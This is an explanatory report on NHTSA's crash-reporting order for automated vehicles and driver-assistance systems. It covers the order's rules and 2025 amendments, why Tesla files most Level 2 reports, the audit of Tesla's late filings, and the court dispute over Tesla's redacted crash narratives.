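# Limits, redactions and transparency disputes in NHTSA's automated vehicle crash data

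## What NHTSA's crash reporting order collects and publishes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US federal agency that regulates motor vehicle safety and oversees recalls. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order 2021-01 ("the order") has required carmakers, software developers and fleet operators to report certain crashes that involve driving automation. NHTSA publishes most of what the companies send in public spreadsheets, which journalists and researchers use to argue about how safe Tesla's Autopilot or a driverless taxi is. The spreadsheets suit that purpose poorly because they give no mileage, they can contain several reports of one crash, some of the reports are unverified, and Tesla has withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information. Much of this follows from what NHTSA designed the order to do.

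### A tool for finding defects

US vehicle safety law lets NHTSA demand reports from "any person" by general or special order. *Hands Off No More* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, describes how NHTSA used this power in 2015 to make 25 manufacturers report ruptured air bag inflators. NHTSA served the automation order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A first amendment that August moved filing to a new web portal but did not change the order's substance.

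NHTSA already received some crash reports, but they were of little help with automation. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that manufacturers filed "early warning" reports on deaths and injuries only once a quarter, and only when somebody had alleged a defect. Those reports did not identify which vehicles had automated systems, and companies that only operated automated vehicles usually had nothing to file. NHTSA wanted to learn of crashes, including minor ones, while the evidence was fresh. Its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) argues that the search for defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur".

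A report under the order is therefore a lead for investigators. NHTSA's staff screen each report, and the agency estimates that three quarters of them take about 15 minutes to screen. If something looks wrong, NHTSA can inspect the vehicle, demand more information from the company or open a defect investigation, which may end in a recall. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice of 26 May, NHTSA restated this purpose, calling the order "an early-warning mechanism", and said that it had not designed the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It also declined to collect fleet mileage, which it can request in a follow-up investigation.

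### Which systems count, and for how long

The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise at all times. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while engaged, at least under set conditions, such as road type and weather, known as its operational design domain (ODD). The levels come from a scale by the engineering society SAE, on which ADS spans Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request, at Level 4 the system needs no standby driver inside its ODD, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere.

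NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, classifies a prototype as an ADS if the finished system is meant to be one, even when a safety operator is on board. A test robotaxi with an employee watching the road is therefore an ADS vehicle, although the employee's task closely resembles a Level 2 driver's.

The order also defines "crash" broadly, as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated vehicle does not have to touch anything. For example, if it brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide, the crash is covered as long as someone alleges that the braking contributed.

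Most misreading of the data comes from the timing rule, which counts a system as engaged if it was in use at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. An attempt to switch it on counts too, even if the system did not engage. A car at 60 miles an hour travels half a mile in 30 seconds. If a driver turns Autopilot off and hits a parked truck 20 seconds later, the system still counts as engaged. NHTSA defends the long window by saying that handing control from machine to human takes time and that drivers can be confused about which of them is driving. It kept the 30-second figure in 2026, partly to keep new reports comparable with old ones. Because of this window, a crash report does not establish that the automation was driving at the moment of impact, let alone that it caused the crash.

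### What companies must report, and by when

The reporting duty applies only to the companies named in the order, called reporting entities, which numbered 106 in May 2026. It begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash, which can be a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. In a comment to NHTSA, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) called this reliance on notice "a significant weakness" because a company that collects little crash data from its cars may never learn of a crash.

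The triggers and deadlines below are those of the third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital for treatment, a vulnerable road user struck, or an air bag deployment | Five calendar days after notice | Five calendar days after notice |
| A vehicle tow-away, with none of the above | Five calendar days after notice | No report |
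| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the month after notice | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, where the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | 15th of the month after notice | No report |
| Any other crash with only minor property damage | No report | No report |

A "vulnerable road user" is anyone not riding in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or person in a wheelchair. The serious triggers apply to everyone in the crash, so if a Level 2 car runs into a van and only the van's air bags go off, the maker of the Level 2 car must report the crash.

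Companies must also update a five-day report when they learn material new information about certain fields, including injury severity and whether the system was engaged. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crashes a year to require a report, compared with 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes, even though millions of privately owned cars have Level 2 systems and ADS fleets are still small. The ADS figure is larger because the order sets a lower reporting threshold for ADS that includes minor crashes, so it isn't evidence that ADS vehicles crash more.

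### What changed in 2025

The 2021 version of the order listed tow-aways among the triggers for both kinds of system, according to EHS Today. The third amendment kept that trigger for ADS but dropped it for Level 2, so older descriptions of the order can mislead. A crash in which a driver using Autopilot hits a barrier and the car needs towing, but no air bags deploy and the driver does not go to hospital, no longer appears in the data. The wording on vulnerable road users also became narrower, changing from crashes that involved such a person to crashes in which a vehicle struck one.

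In June 2025 the deadline for reporting a death, a hospital transport or a crash involving a vulnerable road user also changed, from one day to five. Companies previously had to file an update within ten days, but now do so only when they have new information. For ADS, the $1,000 threshold removed many cases in which another driver bumped a stationary vehicle. When several companies share responsibility for one vehicle, usually only one now has to report. Companies no longer have to file a form for months in which they had no crashes.

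Critics saw the amendment as a favour to Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, was then an adviser to President Trump. The text offers some support for this view, because it removed tow-aways from the Level 2 category. Tesla files most of the reports in that category, so it stood to gain most from the change.

NHTSA attributes the changes to workload. It wrote that one-day reporting forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although its own follow-up often did not begin for several days and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash anyway. It also said duplicate reports had "little investigative value" and sometimes caused confusion. The agency estimates that industry will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. These are plausible reasons for the new deadlines (the deadline in the 2015 inflator order also went from one day to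 five, within three weeks). They do less to explain the change for Level 2 tow-aways, about which NHTSA says only that it wanted to concentrate on the kinds of report that had most informed its safety reviews.

Still, the amendment was hardly tailored to one company. Operators of ADS fleets also gained from the damage threshold, and in 2026 NHTSA rejected a proposal to remove Level 2 systems from the order, a change that would have helped Tesla far more. The agency said Level 2 reports had informed "numerous" investigations.

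That proposal came up during a routine renewal. Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, and NHTSA had last received a three-year approval in March 2023. The agency opened the renewal in March 2026, received fourteen comments, most of them supportive, and announced in May that it would keep the order in its current form. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have amended the order again. The order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the third amendment.

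NHTSA also plans to propose a rule that would turn the order into a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* covered the announcement, and the law firm Sidley noted that the rule might widen the reporting requirements. In May 2026 the agency still described the rule as planned.

### One row of the public file

NHTSA publishes the data in three files, updated monthly: one for ADS, one for Level 2 and one for crashes where the company did not report which type of system was engaged. Reports from before 16 June 2025 are in a separate archive with different columns, so a count that spans that date combines reports made under two sets of rules.

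NHTSA's web page on the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, lists five fields that the agency generates itself. One is the Report ID. For example, 13781-15395 is the ID of a report that Tesla filed as an ADS crash of a Model Y. Walford (2026), who singled out the report in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July 2026, describes the crash as a collision involving a remote operator. Two other fields give the report's version and submission date. If Tesla sends an update, the ID stays the same and the version changes, so anyone who counts rows instead of crashes will count some crashes twice. The last two fields, Same Incident ID and Same Vehicle ID, let readers link reports about the same crash or car, though NHTSA warns that they can be missing or wrong when a company has entered bad data.

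The company supplies the rest of the row. Some columns identify the reporting entity and the vehicle's make, model and model year. Others give the month and year of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and whether police investigated. The last major item is the narrative, a free-text account of what happened before, during and after the impact.

Before publishing crash data, NHTSA withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, the day of the month, and anything else that could identify a person. Readers can still see which model crashed and in which month, but they will have trouble matching the row to a police report or news story unless other details identify the crash.

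A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three further fields as confidential business information (CBI):

- the version of the automation software or system;
- whether the vehicle was within its ODD at the time;
- the narrative.

NHTSA has decided in advance that nothing else on the form is confidential, reasoning that police forces and existing crash databases already make that kind of information public.

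To claim confidentiality for the software version or the ODD answer, the company ticks a box and the form hides the whole response. For the narrative, it must also bracket the specific words it considers confidential, and NHTSA tells companies to keep such claims "narrowly tailored". A notice of redaction then replaces the bracketed text in the public file. The company must separately send the agency's lawyers a letter justifying the claim, with a full copy and a redacted copy of the report.

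NHTSA's investigators therefore still have the complete narrative when it is withheld from the public. The agency keeps the text confidential from the moment a company files a proper request until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the claim.

Redacting the narratives is a serious loss for outsiders, since the other columns record what a car hit but little about how the crash came about. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, used the narratives to sort trivial driverless crashes from serious ones by judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the Level 4 crash involvements studied met that standard or might have. Nobody could repeat this analysis on files with redacted narratives. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection,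 but argues that an account of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) questioned how much the public could learn about those deaths from redacted federal records.

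## Why Tesla files most driver-assistance crash reports

Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), a running investigation for the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Two weeks later, *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla crashes for July 2026, then the highest monthly figure on record and well above the 135 for March. Crashes in the first six months of the year also rose from 180 in 2022 to 261, 269, 476 and 826 in the following four years, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026).

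Four things could explain why Tesla files most of the reports. Tesla's drivers may cover more miles with driver assistance on than other carmakers' drivers do. Tesla may detect more of its crashes than other carmakers do. The reporting rules, or the way Tesla applies them, may have changed. Tesla's systems may also crash more often per mile. The public files contain good evidence about detection and some about changes in reporting, but almost nothing that would distinguish the effect of more miles driven from that of a higher crash rate.

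### How a carmaker finds out about a crash

A company's duty to report begins when it has notice of a crash, so its count depends on how it learns of crashes. The maker of a well-connected car can learn of one without anyone complaining. When the sensors register an impact and the air bags fire, the car sends its maker a record of the event by telemetry, including whether driver assistance was on. The maker's software checks that record against the order's 30-second window and alerts an employee, who files the report.

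A carmaker without such a link has to wait for an owner, a lawyer or a journalist to bring up the crash, and for someone to mention that driver assistance was on. NHTSA warns that a crash may never enter the data if the owner doesn't mention driver assistance and the car has no other evidence of it.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* uses two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in early 2024 as its main example of the problem. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, and both cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company.

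Those investigators came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations. Its March 2026 report on the two crashes shows that Ford had plenty of data. One Ford programme logged speed and BlueCruise status every second on approved roads, and another logged whether the driver was watching the road. But Ford had built both to evaluate BlueCruise, and neither transmitted data on air bag deployments.

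In San Antonio, the last reading Ford received came six seconds before the impact. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency-call feature began trying to reach 911 about two seconds after the crash, but the data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford found out only because a state police officer asked the NTSB about BlueCruise, and the NTSB then called the company.

Each report lists how the company learned of the crash, and the same difference appears across the whole database. The NTSB counted 2,439 Level 2 reports from Tesla for July 2021 to December 2025, and 83% of them gave telemetry as the source. Ford filed 35, of which at most two came from telemetry and 16 came from drivers or their representatives. The two largest totals after Tesla's were 99 and 60, and nine carmakers filed fewer than ten reports each.

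The NTSB's percentages give a rough estimate of how much crash detection affects Tesla's share of reports. Telemetry was the source of about 74% of all reports, and Tesla filed 95% of those. Without the telemetry reports, about 415 reports from Tesla and 330 from everyone else remain, and Tesla's share falls from 85% to about 56%.

The 56% figure may be too low, because owners would have told Tesla about some of the crashes anyway. It may also be too high, because some of the remaining 415 reports may also have depended partly on telemetry. After an owner complains, Tesla can use telemetry to confirm that Autopilot was on, which many of its rivals can't do. Detection probably explains a good part of Tesla's lead but is unlikely to explain all of it.

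It also makes a low count weak evidence of safety. The NTSB concluded that the database probably undercounts Level 2 crashes in the United States.

### Miles, reporting changes and risk

Mileage surely accounts for some of the rest. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla's secrecy, believes that Tesla's cars have driven more miles using driver assistance than any other carmaker's.

But the number of equipped cars alone would not predict an 85% share. The NTSB cites a study by NHTSA and nine carmakers, not including Tesla, which found lane centring on 54% of their 2023 models and adaptive cruise control on 68%. Together those two functions make a Level 2 system. These figures don't measure how much drivers use the functions, and NHTSA does not collect the miles driven with each system on. The NTSB asked it to do so in 2017 and closed the request in 2026 as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded"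 (NTSB, 2026).

Changes in reporting matter more for the growth in Tesla's count than for its share. The June 2025 amendment removed tow-aways from the events that trigger a Level 2 crash report, which should have lowered the count. But Tesla's total for the first half of 2026 was 73% higher than a year earlier. The amendment cannot explain that rise and may hide part of it.

Better record-keeping at Tesla would have the opposite effect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which concerns an investigation into how Full Self-Driving (FSD) copes with glare and airborne dust, mentions "internal data and labeling limitations" that kept Tesla from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes these limitations could have led to under-reporting in some periods. If Tesla now catches crashes it used to miss, some of the growth comes from better records.

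Figures for the most recent months need particular care because later releases can raise them sharply. Electrek found that one monthly release raised the May 2026 figure by 139 crashes, to 207. A reader of the previous release would have seen about 68 crashes for May, half the figure for March, and might have concluded that crashes were falling.

Totals for past years can differ too. Electrek's numbers imply about 2,940 Tesla crashes before 2026, some 500 more than the NTSB counted. Part of the gap may come from late filings, and part from Electrek's count starting earlier, in 2019.

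The remaining possibility is that Tesla's systems crash more often per mile. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the company, argues that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Between January and September 2026, crashes with air bag deployments rose 186% from a year earlier to 414 on city and other non-highway roads, and 160% to 536 on highways.

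These increases are large, but the comparison with mileage has weaknesses. The crash counts cover both Autopilot and FSD, because Tesla withholds the software version, while the mileage comes from Tesla's safety reports on FSD. In those reports, 42% of miles were driven off highways, up from 36% about a year earlier. City driving is harder, so the crash rate could rise without any change in the software. Better crash detection would also raise the reported rate.

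Electrek says, more cautiously, that the crash rate per mile may or may not be falling. Only Tesla has the mileage data needed to find out.

### Proposals to change the notice rule

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to look for reportable crashes if they have the technical means to receive data from their cars or monitor the cars' performance. It argues that under the current rule, a company can say it had nothing to report because it did not collect the data, even while it uses other data from the same cars for development. The Ford case fits that description, although Ford reported both crashes once it knew of them.

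In April 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require telemetry in every new car capable of Level 2 driving, so that the manufacturer learns of any crash that meets the order's criteria.

Consumer Reports' proposal could cover cars that are already on the road, but NHTSA would have to decide what counts as being able to receive data. Ford's customers can opt out of data sharing and keep BlueCruise, and the emergency-call feature works only if the driver has turned it on, which the San Antonio driver probably had not. The NTSB's proposal avoids that problem but would take years to reach most of the fleet. Under either proposal, other carmakers would probably report many more crashes even if their cars were no more dangerous than before.

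NHTSA did not change the notice rule when it renewed the order, and does not appear to have answered either proposal directly. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford said it would take the NTSB's recommendations "under serious consideration" and stressed the role of alcohol in the crashes. The NTSB's recommendations to Ford concerned driver monitoring, automatic braking and speed, so Ford was not promising to detect crashes better.

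### Unverified reports and repeated rows

Companies must file even unverified information, so first reports are quick but often incomplete. Telemetry can show almost immediately that an air bag went off, but it may not show whether anyone was hurt, whether the passengers wore seat belts or whether the road was wet. A customer's complaint may describe the injuries well but be wrong about whether Autopilot was on.

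Companies have no duty to look for missing details. Electrek found that Tesla lists the crash severity as "Unknown" in the great majority of its reports, which does not mean that nobody was hurt.

Some reports do not belong in the data. The NTSB found 35 Ford reports in the files but only 31 on NHTSA's online dashboard, probably because NHTSA had decided that Ford did not need to report some of them, for example because BlueCruise was off. Under earlier versions of the order, companies also sometimes filed Level 2 crashes as ADS crashes, or vice versa. NHTSA has been working with the companies to correct this.

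Repeated rows cause a different kind of error. Suppose that a carmaker and the supplier of its driver-assistance software both report the same crash, and that the carmaker later files an update because an injury proved worse than it first seemed. The file now has three rows, shown here with invented identifiers:

| Row | Company | Report ID | Version | Same Incident ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carmaker | 500-21 | 1 | K7 |
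| 2 | Carmaker | 500-21 | 2 | K7 |
| 3 | Software supplier | 800-04 | 1 | K7 |

The three rows describe one crash. Keeping only the latest version of each Report ID removes row 1, and grouping the other two rows by Same Incident ID combines them into a single crash.

The grouping works only if both companies enter matching details. If the supplier mistypes the vehicle identification number, row 3 may get a different Same Incident ID or none, and the crash will count twice. NHTSA warns that the ID can also differ between versions of a single report, so removing old versions before grouping is safer.

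Duplicate reports probably explain little of Tesla's 85% share. Tesla develops its own driver-assistance software, so a second company will rarely report the same car's crash, and Electrek kept only the latest version of each report.

### The audit of Tesla's late reports

Tesla has filed some reports late despite its good telemetry. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ25002), its standard procedure for checking whether a company has complied with the law. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists about 120 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. That is equivalent to about 5% of Tesla's Level 2 reports through the end of 2025.

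Most of the crashes fell under the older deadlines, which gave Tesla one day after notice to report the most serious crashes and five days to report those that qualified only because an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed. Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It told NHTSA that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

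The reporting deadline starts when a company has notice of a crash, so a long delay after the crash does not prove a violation. If a faulty part stopped a car from transmitting, Tesla may not have known about the crash. The case is harder to judge if the data reached Tesla's servers but its software did not identify the crash.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 25 September, required Tesla to give the date it first had notice of each crash and to explain each delay. NHTSA also asked for a history of outages in Tesla's databases and telemetry since August 2021, and for details of any communication modules that had not worked as designed.

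NHTSA had also received allegations that some crashes reported by Tesla's customers had never reached the database, and it told Tesla to list any such cases. On 10 October, it revised the request, replacing the list with a question about how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry does not support. A company that waited for telemetry to confirm every allegation would report too few crashes. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, and whether it had finished searching older data that its systems had failed to flag.

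Late reports can also delay the search for defects. At least one report on the audit list, 13781-7181, also appears in NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility. The only fatal crash in that investigation's summary happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. According to NHTSA, Tesla began work the next day on an update to the software that detects when its cameras' view is impaired.

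Tesla's initial response to the audit was due on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated the same day, Tesla asked to keep the marked parts of that response secret permanently, arguing that they reveal how its cars transmit data and how it identifies incidents. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published findings or closed the audit, so the public still does not know how many Tesla crashes are missing from the data, or from which years.

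## The dispute over Tesla's redacted driver-assistance reports

On virtually every Level 2 report, Tesla claims confidentiality for all three fields that NHTSA allows a company to withhold: the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its ODD. Lambert found that Tesla had withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports for every year since 2019, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld essentially none of theirs.

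Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* counted 3,953 Tesla reports, and only two lacked the notice of redaction. One had an empty narrative field. In the other, about a 2023 crash in Onamia, Minnesota, Tesla wrote that it had added the crash by mistake and that neither Autopilot nor FSD was involved. Electrek concludes that Tesla publishes a narrative when it makes the company look good. One mistaken report is weak evidence for that, because a note that the crash didn't belong in the data contains nothing worth keeping secret.

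Electrek points out that without the version field, a reader can't tell whether basic Autopilot or FSD was on. Basic Autopilot mainly keeps a car in its lane and at a chosen speed on highways, while FSD also makes turns and handles city streets. With the ODD field also missing, a reader can't tell whether the driver was using the system in conditions it was designed for.

### How a confidentiality claim works

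Part 512 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs these confidentiality claims, and Tesla also uses it when NHTSA asks follow-up questions about its crash reports. On 16 December 2025, Tesla requested confidential treatment for its answers about 22 reported crashes, and on 9 March 2026 it did the same for its answers about eight. In a December 2024 letter, Tesla argued that releasing its submission on a single crash would show competitors how its software works, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates a crash.

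Those arguments are easier to accept for an engineering file than for a paragraph saying that a car left the road and hit a tree. But the procedure favours the company in both cases, because the text stays hidden while a claim is pending, even if the claim is weak. Anyone who wants the text has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and, if NHTSA refuses, go to court.

### The Washington Post's lawsuit

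The Washington Post sued NHTSA in May 2024 to get the agency's records on the safety of cars with driver assistance, including the fields missing from the public crash data. The federal district court in Washington assigned the case, *WP Company LLC v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, to Judge Tanya Chutkan, according to the docket on Law360.

NHTSA relied mainly on FOIA Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person, including a company. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the appeals court in Washington defines trade secrets narrowly, as things used in making a product. In 2001, in another case against NHTSA, that court held that information about the features and performance of air bags was not a trade secret. A crash narrative also describes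 how a finished product performed, so the Post's case depended on whether the information was confidential.

The Supreme Court made it easier for companies to establish that information is confidential in its 2019 decision *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Courts had generally required proof of substantial competitive harm when the government compelled a company to hand over the information. They now ask whether the company customarily and actually keeps it private. But under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, the agency must also show that it is reasonably foreseeable that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

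Tesla and NHTSA both asked for summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to assess each version of its software and work out how many crashes involved each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. In its motion, quoted by Hurd (2025) in *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*, Tesla warned that competitors could draw "speculative conclusions" from preliminary reports and use them to promote their own products.

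Tesla's argument has some merit. Suppose the public file linked 40 crashes to one software version and 10 to another. The first version might be more dangerous, or it might have driven four times as many miles. Outsiders couldn't tell, because the file has no mileage. But Tesla could correct the mistake by publishing the mileage for each version, and redacting the versions also keeps the public from drawing accurate conclusions. If one version really did crash more often per mile, disclosure would hurt Tesla's sales, but buyers would want to know about the crashes. Hurd makes a similar objection, asking whether NHTSA's job is to protect the company's interests or the public's safety.

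The Post replied that such details are hardly secret, because Tesla drivers can already see them on the car's touchscreen or in the phone app.

### What the court decided

The court ruled partly for each side on 25 March 2026. The table combines accounts from FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) and Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), which appeared on 6 April.

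| Information | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's narratives | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's ODD answers | NHTSA did not show that disclosure would cause harm |
| Information from other manufacturers | NHTSA did not justify its redactions |
| Exact crash locations | Undecided, pending more evidence about privacy |

In deciding whether the information was confidential, the court considered how Tesla itself treats it, not how the industry does, so the openness of GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota carried little legal weight. The court also held that a company's request for secrecy and NHTSA's agreement to it do not by themselves prove that information is confidential. The agency therefore lost on the other manufacturers' data. Tesla did better because it supplied its own evidence, which filled gaps in NHTSA's.

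NHTSA's past decisions still helped Tesla. According to FOIA Advisor, the court found that the agency had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, with few exceptions, and that Tesla had reasonably relied on this. The reasoning is somewhat circular, because NHTSA's earlier willingness to keep the reports secret became a reason to let the agency keep withholding them.

The court rejected the Post's argument about touchscreens and phone apps. Tesla wanted to protect the combined data showing which versions appear across thousands of crashes, and a driver can look up only one car's version. This reasoning seems right for the versions, but it does less to justify withholding the narratives, since the driver, the police and any witnesses may already know most of what happened.

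To show foreseeable harm, an agency must point to genuine damage to the company's business that would discourage others from submitting similar information. The discouragement requirement is hard to apply to the order, because carmakers must report these crashes whether or not NHTSA publishes the narratives, and they risk daily fines if they don't. Disclosure might lead them to write vaguer narratives, but they would still be legally required to file.

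The court found a genuine dispute over whether disclosing the ODD answers would do any harm, so NHTSA could not win on that point without more evidence. Withholding these answers was understandably harder to defend, because they reveal little about how Tesla built the software but could show the public whether drivers often use the system where it isn't meant to work.

The Post also wanted the address, postcode and coordinates of each crash, which NHTSA had withheld on privacy grounds under a different exemption. The court thought the privacy interest was "barely greater than de minimis" at most, because the spreadsheet doesn't identify anyone by itself. But it asked for more information before deciding. Exact locations would make it much easier to find each crash's police report and learn some of what the narrative leaves out.

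FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The court held that NHTSA had met this duty. The ruling is a substantial win for Tesla, which can keep withholding whole narratives even though NHTSA asked for narrow confidentiality claims.

As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have appealed, and NHTSA does not appear to have released the ODD answers. In October, Lambert still described that field as blacked out. The narratives of Tesla's Robotaxi crashes became public in May 2026, but those of its Level 2 crashes did not.

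### Matching redacted reports to known crashes

Electrek has tried to recover some of the missing information by comparing Tesla's reports with local news. The public file still gives the city, the month, the vehicle, the type of road, the speed before the crash and the time in UTC. Electrek converts the time to the local time zone, looks for a fatal crash that matches the report, and checks that no other crash in that city and month also matches.

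For example, police said that a three-wheeled motorcycle and another vehicle collided at an intersection in Moraine, Ohio, at about 8:15 p.m. on 23 July 2025, killing the 55-year-old rider. Local news outlets described the other vehicle as "a sedan" and did not mention Tesla or driver assistance.

Tesla's report describes a fatal collision between a 2024 Model X and a motorcycle in Moraine that month, at 00:09 UTC. Ohio is four hours behind UTC in summer, so the local time was 8:09 p.m. the previous day, six minutes before the time police gave. Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that July. The match is convincing, although the Model X is an SUV, not a sedan. Electrek attributes this discrepancy to a common error in early news reports.

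In another case, Electrek used the method in reverse, starting with a crash in the news and checking the federal data for it. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. The crash was missing from the federal data at first. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that it appeared in NHTSA's next release, with driver assistance marked "Verified Engaged".

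Electrek had confirmed nine matches by mid-October, and Hill and Parkinson reported three more in November. These matches are not a representative sample of Tesla's nearly 4,000 reports. The method depends on local journalists having covered a crash in some detail, so it is best suited to fatal crashes, and Electrek deliberately looked for crashes whose coverage had not mentioned driver assistance.

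### Why "engaged" does not mean "caused"

In the Moraine report, Tesla marked the system "Verified Engaged" and gave a speed of 49 miles an hour. The order covers crashes in which the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may already have switched it off. Even if the system was still on at impact, another road user may have made the crash unavoidable.

The same rule weakens one of Electrek's inferences. In Batavia, Illinois, a Model Y turned left across the path of a pickup truck in March 2026, and a passenger in the Tesla died. Tesla's report gives the car's movement as "Making Left Turn" and its speed as 24 miles an hour. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, reasons that the system was almost certainly FSD, because basic Autopilot can't turn onto a cross street. But the driver could have used Autopilot on the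 main road, taken over, and made the turn by hand a few seconds later, and Tesla would still have reported the system as engaged. Lambert adds that even if FSD was active, that would not make it responsible for the crash.

Drivers can also override a system without switching it off. Federal investigators established that one driver had done so (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Something similar may have happened in Clute, Texas, where a Model 3 left the road at 104 miles an hour and its driver died. Police suspected a medical emergency. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged, but the public columns don't show whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

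In other cases, the missing narrative could implicate the software. Two 2020 Model 3s came to a stop in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them from behind. Both drivers died. Popa (2026) notes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla reported driver assistance as engaged and the speed as zero in both crashes. The system may have stopped the cars without good reason or because the drivers had stopped responding, or the drivers may have braked. A short, honest narrative might show which of these happened, and Tesla's telemetry probably could.

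### NHTSA's use of the full reports

The best reply to Tesla's critics is that NHTSA can still read the information redacted from the public reports. The agency used such reports in 2024, when it opened an investigation of FSD in poor visibility after four crashes reported under the order, one of them fatal. In its request for information, NHTSA also said that drivers might not have known they were responsible for deciding whether conditions suited the system.

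NHTSA then asked Tesla for more data and eventually identified nine incidents. Tesla's analysis found that the camera software update it began in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's answers. In these, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or warned the driver too late, and each time it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

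An outsider would have struggled to find this pattern in the public file, where the narratives and software versions are blank. So the order can serve its main purpose, finding defects, without full publication. This rebuts the charge that Tesla's redactions keep its crashes from the regulator. But the public still can't check whether NHTSA has read the evidence correctly, and the agency has made a serious mistake with Tesla's data before.

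### The Autosteer data

In January 2017, NHTSA closed an investigation into a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida and announced that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-keeping function. The rate had apparently dropped from 1.3 to 0.8 air bag deployments per million miles. NHTSA did not publish the numbers of crashes and miles it used to calculate these rates. The rates also covered all driving before and after installation, whether or not the driver had Autopilot on.

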